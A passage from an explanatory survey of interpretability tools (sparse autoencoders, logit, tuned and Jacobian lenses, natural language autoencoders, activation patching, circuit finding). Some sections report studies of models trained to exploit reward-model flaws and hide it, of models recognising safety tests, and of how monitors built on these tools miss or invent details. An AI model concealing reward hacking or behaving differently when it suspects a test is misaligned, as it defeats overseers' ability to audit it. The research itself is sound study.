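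Cassano and colleagues therefore used the latents only to find the unwanted object. They replaced the activation of each patch containing the object, and of each neighbouring patch, with that of a random patch elsewhere in the same image, so every activation came from the generator itself. This cut the artifact rate from 57% to 16.3%, with almost the same rate of removal (85.4%, against 87.2% for SAeUron in their tests). The method preserved other styles more often but other objects slightly less often. Images from which dogs or humans had been removed hardly improved.

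Human annotators confirmed the difference for *SAEmnesia* (2026), a follow-up to SAeUron that uses labels during training to tie each concept to a single latent. In a sample of 150 images, a majority of the 18 annotators saw artifacts in 90.7% of the *SAEmnesia* images and 10% of the patch-replacement images. The vision-language model detected artifacts in only 39.5% of the *SAEmnesia* images, so the automatic figures probably understate the damage. Cassano is also the first author of *SAEmnesia*, which makes the criticism more credible.

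Relying on a classifier can also make a method look worse than it is. An attack that adds optimised words to the prompt sharply lowers SAeUron's removal rate for objects. But Cywiński and Deja found that the attack hardly increased the images' similarity to the object's name, according to CLIP. With no clear object in the picture, the classifier's answer is close to random, so the attack only has to continue until the classifier happens to name the removed object.

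### SAE latents against simpler tools

*AxBench* compares SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatically generated labels for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they had a language model write 72 passages containing it, and they trained the methods that need labelled data on these and 72 passages without it. The detection test includes hard cases where a related word appears in a different sense.

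In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, $3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c)$. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. For each concept, the steering strength is chosen using five instructions and tested on five others.

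| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, uses labelled passages to train a single direction per concept jointly for detection and steering.

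The SAEs' poor detection score is mostly due to the latents' labels. Choosing the latent that best separates the labelled passages raises the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914, so detection on this benchmark doesn't require much understanding of the text. Integrated gradients, the input attribution method, scored 0.426, which is worse than guessing.

Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. The linear probe is almost the best detector, yet it steers worse than the SAE. This would happen if the probe's weights partly cancel out distracting signals instead of following the concept, as in the brightness example for concept activation vectors. Choosing an SAE latent that detects better didn't improve steering either. The difference of means steered better than the SAE, but its score was still poor, at 0.239 out of 2.

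### Attempts to close the gap

ReFT-r1 comes closer to prompting, especially on the smaller model, where it scored 0.633 at one layer against 0.698 for prompting. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at best. However, ReFT-r1 needs someone to name the concept and supply examples first, so it doesn't use discovered features.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* chose the wrong latents. They label latents with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matches "baseball" if it is active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and is rarely active in other posts. They then keep only latents with a high output score, an estimate of how well a latent can steer the model. They take the 50 best matches and tune the steering strength separately for each.

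Latents chosen in this way steered nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. This is a large improvement, since SAEs had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on Gemma-2-9B in *AxBench*, compared with about 0.6 for LoRA. Some SAE latents are therefore good for steering. But the procedure keeps the latents that look easiest to steer with, whereas *AxBench* fixed the concepts beforehand, so a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no suitable latent. The labels also require a tagged dataset, which removes part of the appeal of an unsupervised method.

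Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable when comparing methods of finding directions, but it matters much less to someone who only wants the model to talk about a particular topic, such as baseball.

### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a more practical task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to do well, because a few meaningful latents should leave it less room than an ordinary probe has to rely on quirks of the training prompts.

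The SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect. The team became less confident in its original argument and, partly because of this result, gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. One task isn't enough to judge whether SAEs are useful, and this one suited ordinary probes because the concept was known and labelled examples were available. But many practical monitoring tasks also meet these conditions, and there is little reason to begin them with an SAE.

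*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar experience. The researchers looked specifically for settings where SAEs should have an advantage and repeatedly found promising results, but these disappeared once they had worked hard enough on a simpler method for comparison.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Discovered features are still most useful for exploration. An SAE doesn't need a concept chosen in advance, so one of its latents may represent something researchers didn't expect. The latent shared by cats and dogs is a small example, since nobody would have collected labelled images of "animal heads in the first ten steps".

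There is still little evidence that exploring a model with an SAE works better than simpler kinds of exploration. Testing this would require a comparison in which one group looks for an unknown fault with an SAE and another spends the same time reading the model's mistakes. Still, SAEs are easy to combine with simpler tools. A researcher can use latents to form a hypothesis, collect examples of the suspected concept, and then build a difference-of-means direction to detect it. Cassano's patch replacement similarly uses latents to locate the object and a different operation to remove it.

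### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, announced a broader change of direction. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but Nanda had already told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in an interview that this hadn't worked out. Networks turned out to be too messy, and Nanda saw no realistic way to understand them well enough to give the firm safety guarantees some people want. Partial understanding had still been useful.

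*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the new approach, in which researchers choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for the real problem. They should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and use or invent more complicated ones only when those fail. The team still welcomes exploration driven by curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit and then checking the findings on a proxy task.

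In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that this way of judging methods favours whatever beats the simple baselines, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the model. Interpretability methods also take more resources to run than methods that treat the model as a black box, so they start at a disadvantage. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that people can rarely say in advance what a major discovery will be good for, citing Newton and Darwin.

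These are good reasons for some researchers to keep pursuing a fuller understanding, and Barez and colleagues list both the ambitious and the pragmatic programmes among six current orientations in the field. The same reasons are weaker support for using an SAE on a practical problem. A prompt and a linear probe are quick to try, so a latent proposed as a detector or a control should do better than both or offer something they can't.

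## Reading a model's intermediate states as words

SAE latents come without names, but a language model's last step already turns activations into words by converting the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied that step to earlier layers and called the method the logit lens.

### The logit lens

The model's output step rescales the final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. The softmax function then converts these scores, or logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The logit lens does the same with the activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$:

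$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The dimensions match because every layer adds its result to the same residual stream. The final activation is $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing.

Suppose a model has four layers, two numbers in its residual stream and three tokens in its vocabulary. The rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "Tokyo", (0, 1) for "Japan" and (−1, −1) for "rice". The prompt is "The capital of the country where sushi began is". Leaving out the rescaling, the readout at the last word might be:

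| After layer | Activation | Scores for Tokyo, Japan, rice | Top token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | −1, −1, 2 | rice | 0.91 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0, 2, −2 | Japan | 0.87 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | Tokyo | 0.73 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | 4, 0, −4 | Tokyo | 0.98 |

The table is consistent with the model first identifying the country and then retrieving its capital. But later layers might ignore the "Japan" component, and only an intervention such as activation patching can test whether they use it.

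The "rice" at layer 1 is harder to interpret. The model may represent food at that point, or it may store "Japan" along (−1, −1), a direction that later layers convert into the one the output step uses for "Japan". In that case, "rice" is an artifact of decoding layer 1 with the output step's directions.

### Learning a translation for each layer

Early layers of real models often produce readouts like this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, in which the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The logit lens also failed on BLOOM, another open model. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to representational drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently.

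The tuned lens corrects for drift by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, while the language model itself stays fixed:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. On the same GPT-Neo prompt, the tuned lens gave readable predictions in the early layers. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, it was more predictive and reliable than the logit lens, and its predictions approached the final output smoothly from layer to layer.

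Training the translation to match the model's final output can hide intermediate steps. In the toy model, a translation that maps $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(-2h_1 - 2h_2,\ h_1 - h_2)$ turns the layer-1 activation into (4, 0), which reads as "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.98. That matches the final answer, but the model may have computed only "Japan" by layer 1. Like any probe, the translation can pick up a correlation that the model has not yet used. The paper's causal experiments offer some reassurance, since they indicate that the tuned lens relies on similar features to the model.

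### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text, rather than imitating the final prediction.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. The method computes the Jacobian from a position $t$ to the same or a later position $t'$, then averages over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

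$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\, \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}, \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $L$ stands for the final layer. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates what an activation represents from what one prompt happens to do with it. Suppose a small step along some direction has these effects on two token scores:

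| Prompt | Effect on "Japan" | Effect on "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the capital of sushi's home country | 1 | 6 |
| Asks which country makes a certain car | 4 | −1 |
| Begins an essay on Japanese gardens | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The derivative from the first prompt alone would give "Tokyo", while the average gives "Japan". If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the effects cancel in the average and the lens won't show the connection. A derivative also describes only a small step, a limitation that concept activation vectors share.

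The Jacobian lens produces meaningful readouts in some earlier layers where the logit lens does not. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a request to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the top tokens in intermediate layers included "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". The first two are unsurprising after a prompt about introspection, but "halfway" and "done" are more informative because they track progress through the task and appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token.

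The researchers also read two models they knew to be misaligned. One had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used for training, and its readouts included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readouts included "secretly" and "trick". The researchers already knew what to look for, which makes relevant words easier to notice in a long ranked list.

Interventions give stronger evidence. The paper uses the term "J-space" for activations that can be built from a few of the lens's word directions. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, and removing the newly added J-space content largely undid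 the improvement. So at least some of what the lens reads affects behaviour. The paper compares the J-space with the "global workspace" in a theory of human conscious access, but takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

The lens's readouts are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

### Leaving out the noisy positions

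The Jacobian lens gives every token position the same weight, including some whose derivatives are very noisy. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, October 2026) first groups similar activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters.

For example, suppose the effect of a direction on "Japan" is 2.0 in one cluster, 2.2 in a second and −9 in a noisy third. With clusters of equal size, the plain average is −1.6, which has the wrong sign. Weights of ½, ½ and 0 give 2.1. The weighted lens is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original without other changes.

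The J++ lens also uses layer-wise relevance propagation (the method behind CRP) to change how the backward pass computes the derivatives, and it filters out spurious tokens afterwards. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Their short report doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed, and they ask readers to treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

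### From a word list to a paragraph

These lenses return a ranked list of tokens, and the reader has to guess how the words fit together. "Reward" and "even" at the top of a list could mean the model predicts a reward for even numbers or a penalty for them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description instead. The description applies to a single activation, whereas the label of an SAE latent has to cover every input that activates the latent.

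Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and writes a description $z$. The second, the activation reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

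$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Training has two stages:

1. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.
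2. The verbalizer then writes descriptions of new activations. The reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through sampled text, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction. A further penalty keeps its writing close to normal language.

The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

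### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. These results show that training improves the descriptions, but not that NLAs are the best tool for these tasks, since a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five.

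In one case study, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some faulty training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

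They also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In one test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference $\Delta$ for steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

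The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. This is good evidence that the description matched something the model used, since the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar test on a rhyming couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description changed the rhyme about half the time.

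### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. To look for such recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated awareness of being tested. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this method flagged 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations. It flagged 16% in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested.

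These percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, checking 50 per response would wrongly flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of responses. The difference between tests and ordinary use is more useful than either figure alone, and it changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from "this is a test". In a blackmail scenario, however, the method flagged fewer responses than a search of the model's written text, because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short passage.

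### The auditing benchmark

In the most demanding test, an AI agent had to find out why a model misbehaved. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

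That is a clear improvement, but the agents with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of attempts. They also benefited from earlier work, which had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer where the researchers trained the NLA. The output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained fictional documents about the flaws, a simple text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

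### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. One description for the rhyming couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean history, named a source that the passage didn't include. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

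Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check their conclusions with other methods. But they could only measure accuracy for claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable way to check claims such as "the model suspects a trick", so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

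### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

The reconstructor may recover an activation more accurately from a false description than from a true one. Suppose the first number in an activation represents Korean court history, the second represents King Jungjong, and the activation is (1, 0). The reconstructor produces (0.7, 0) from the accurate description "Korean historical records", with a squared error of 0.09. It produces (0.9, 0.2) from "a chronicle of King Jungjong", with a squared error of 0.05. The second description is false because the text never mentions the king, but it receives the higher reward because it conveys the court history theme more strongly.

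Real NLAs show signs of this. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is encouraging. But deleting false claims related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, so some false claims apparently help reconstruction. Both patterns were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

The loss also does not constrain what the words mean. If the verbalizer always swapped "rewarded" and "penalised", and the reconstructor always swapped them back, the reconstructions would be just as good. Only the first training stage and the penalty on unusual writing tie the words to their ordinary meanings. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

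To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there probably isn't much information hidden in the exact wording or order. But if the NLAs consistently swapped two meanings, the swap could survive translation, and only tests against known facts or interventions like the "penalty" edit would reveal it.

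Finally, the verbalizer is a full language model, so it can make inferences. If an activation encodes only "Korea" and "sixteenth century", the verbalizer might add the name of a plausible king. A linear probe has much less capacity to add information that isn't in the activation. NLAs also leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and an accurate description can omit a fact an auditor needs.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

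Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

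This is partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Investigations of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI agents, also often depend on what a model represented internally when it acted.

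Translating activations into text is proving easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the rate of invented details in the descriptions supports that caution. A false alarm from a monitor takes someone time to check, but an innocuous description is weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

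## Testing which internal states cause an output

Activation patching can test whether later layers use the information the logit lens decodes, such as "Japan" in the sushi example. It copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes.

### Three runs on two prompts

Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model predicts "Paris". Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", it predicts "Rome". To find out which internal states make the difference, one runs the model three times:

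1. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source) and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt (the target) and record the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. The rest of the network then runs as normal.

Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where the difference between the landmarks matters.

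Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts patch large open models. When they copied the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum run, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for that activation, so a state can be enough to produce an answer before the logit lens ranks that answer first.

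In these models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens at that position and earlier ones. The opening "The" comes before the landmark, so its activations are identical in both runs and patching them changes nothing. The patched positions must also correspond between the two runs. Llama-3.1-70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so it is sensible to match the last token of one name with the last token of the other.

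### Measuring the change

The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Normalising it gives the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}}$$

The numbers below are invented, for a model with 80 layers.

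| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum, unpatched | 9 | 15 | −6 | 0 |
| Landmark patched at layer 20 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Landmark patched at layer 60 | 9 | 14 | −5 | 0.1 |
| Last word patched at layer 60 | 14 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 0.95 |
| Eiffel Tower, unpatched | 14 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

For the first patch, $R = (2 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.8$. The pattern would suggest that the relevant information is at the landmark's position at layer 20 and has reached the last word by layer 60. The 0.95 is less informative than it looks, because after the final layer the output depends only on the last word's state, so patching it there always gives exactly 1.

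In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend trying several measures but trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on logits are roughly additive. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises the logits of all city names equally. The effect on probability, however, depends on the starting logit difference. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only tokens, adding 2 to the difference would raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 1.8% if the difference started at −6, but from 27% to 73% if it started at −1.

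The choice of metric affects where researchers locate a fact. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. A ratio measuring how strongly the effect concentrated on the last token of the subject was 4.33 when the metric was probability and 1.22 when it was logit difference.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model can raise it. If a patch lowers both scores to 5, the logit difference rises from −6 to 0 and $R$ is 0.6, even though the score for "Paris" has fallen from 9 to 5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual scores as well.

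### Restoring an answer and breaking it

One can copy activations in either direction. Denoising copies a state from the clean run, which gives the answer under study, into a corrupted run that doesn't. It tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run, which tests whether the original state was necessary. The results can differ. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third that produces the answer:

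| Patch | The third component needs both A and B | It needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | Destroys the answer | No effect |

A researcher who used only one direction would miss A in one of these two cases.

Denoising can also miss earlier steps. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's saved value recovers the answer because that value already includes the head's contribution, but restoring only the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies both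 the head and the neuron.

In the example with the two landmarks, a single patch both supplies "Eiffel Tower" and removes "Colosseum". If the patch doesn't change the output, the patched state may not hold the information, or a second copy of "Colosseum" elsewhere may have outweighed the patch.

### What the comparison holds fixed

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that process landmarks. Translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian locates those that represent the language, and changing "the city of" to "the country of" locates those that select which fact to retrieve. None of these comparisons finds a component that does the same thing in both runs, such as one that makes the model predict a place name.

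Some researchers skip the second prompt and set activations to zero, which is called zero ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that this can make neurons seem to carry information they don't. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen3 model lowered the logit difference on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons therefore can't have carried the information about which capital to name. Zeroing them lowered the logit difference by removing a constant that later layers relied on.

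### The gradient shortcut

Patching every layer of an 80-layer model at each of ten positions takes 800 runs, and testing single neurons takes far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $h$ is an activation in the target run, $h'$ is its replacement and $M$ is the logit difference, then

$$M(h') - M(h) \approx (h' - h)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

Two forward runs supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies every gradient.

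This is input attribution moved inside the network. If $h$ is the input itself and the replacement is all zeros, the formula becomes gradient times input with the sign reversed. It therefore has the same weakness. For the one-variable network that motivated integrated gradients, $M = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h)$, the estimates are:

| Patch | True effect | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
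| From 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| From 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

As with saliency maps, the estimate misses effects where the function is flat. It also exaggerates effects where the function is about to flatten. Integrated gradients corrects both errors but requires more passes through the model.

Better gradient estimates don't account for interactions between components. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one alone has no effect, but corrupting both destroys the answer. Adding up individual effects therefore gives the wrong total, even when each is measured exactly. A reasonable compromise is to shortlist components by gradient estimate and then measure their true effects by patching. Yavuz did this in a later experiment with the 300 top-ranked neurons.

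### A circuit for choosing a name

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. The most studied example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name (here, Mary) above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

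Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. To separate direct from indirect effects, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths, such as the direct one to the final scores. The replacement came from the same sentence with three unrelated names. They worked backwards from the output:

1. Three heads had a large positive direct effect on the scores. They mostly read from "Mary" and copied that name to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. In a test of whether they copy names in general, the right name was among their top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
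2. Four earlier heads determined where the name movers read from, by steering them away from "John".
3. Those four depended on heads that detect a repeated name. Their signal was mostly about position. Changing the position information caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the four heads themselves, while changing the name at the same position caused less than 8%.

The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In effect, it finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

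This account predicts that repeating "Mary" will cause the model to make more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" led the model to give "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. The prediction held, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

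### Components that hide each other

When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do something else or contribute little, had taken over their role. Wang and colleagues called eight of these heads backup name movers.

Backups make important components look less important than they are when those components are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 to the logit difference would appear to contribute only 0.6. They note that such an effect is usually still visible. In GPT-2 small, however, a test that removed the name movers together would have shown almost no effect.

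Backups also make a circuit harder to evaluate. Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's, which is the basis for the claim that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. But a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. If a model contained two identical circuits, either of which was enough, one alone would score perfectly even though it was only half the explanation.

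To test for completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared what was left. The two stayed close for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head version, but its incompleteness was easier to show.

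### Scoring a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything replaced. If the Eiffel Tower prompt gives 4, replacing everything with Colosseum activations gives −6, and the circuit alone gives 3, then $f = 9/10$.

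Faithfulness, $f$, can exceed 1 because some components lower the score of the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both calculated over a range of circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under $f$, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between $f$ and 1, so zero is best. A method whose circuits always scored 1.5 would get a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, so it would rate well for finding whatever helps the model succeed but poorly for explaining what the model does.

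### Finding circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so several methods automate the search. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection (an edge) at a time and deleting those whose patching barely changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge with the gradient shortcut and keeps the highest-scoring ones. EAP-IG does the same with integrated gradients. Other methods train a mask that removes as many edges as possible while preserving the behaviour.

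A community competition later tested new methods on the benchmark, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The table gives CMD, where lower is better, and its last two rows are competition entries.

| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
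| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (varying the inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
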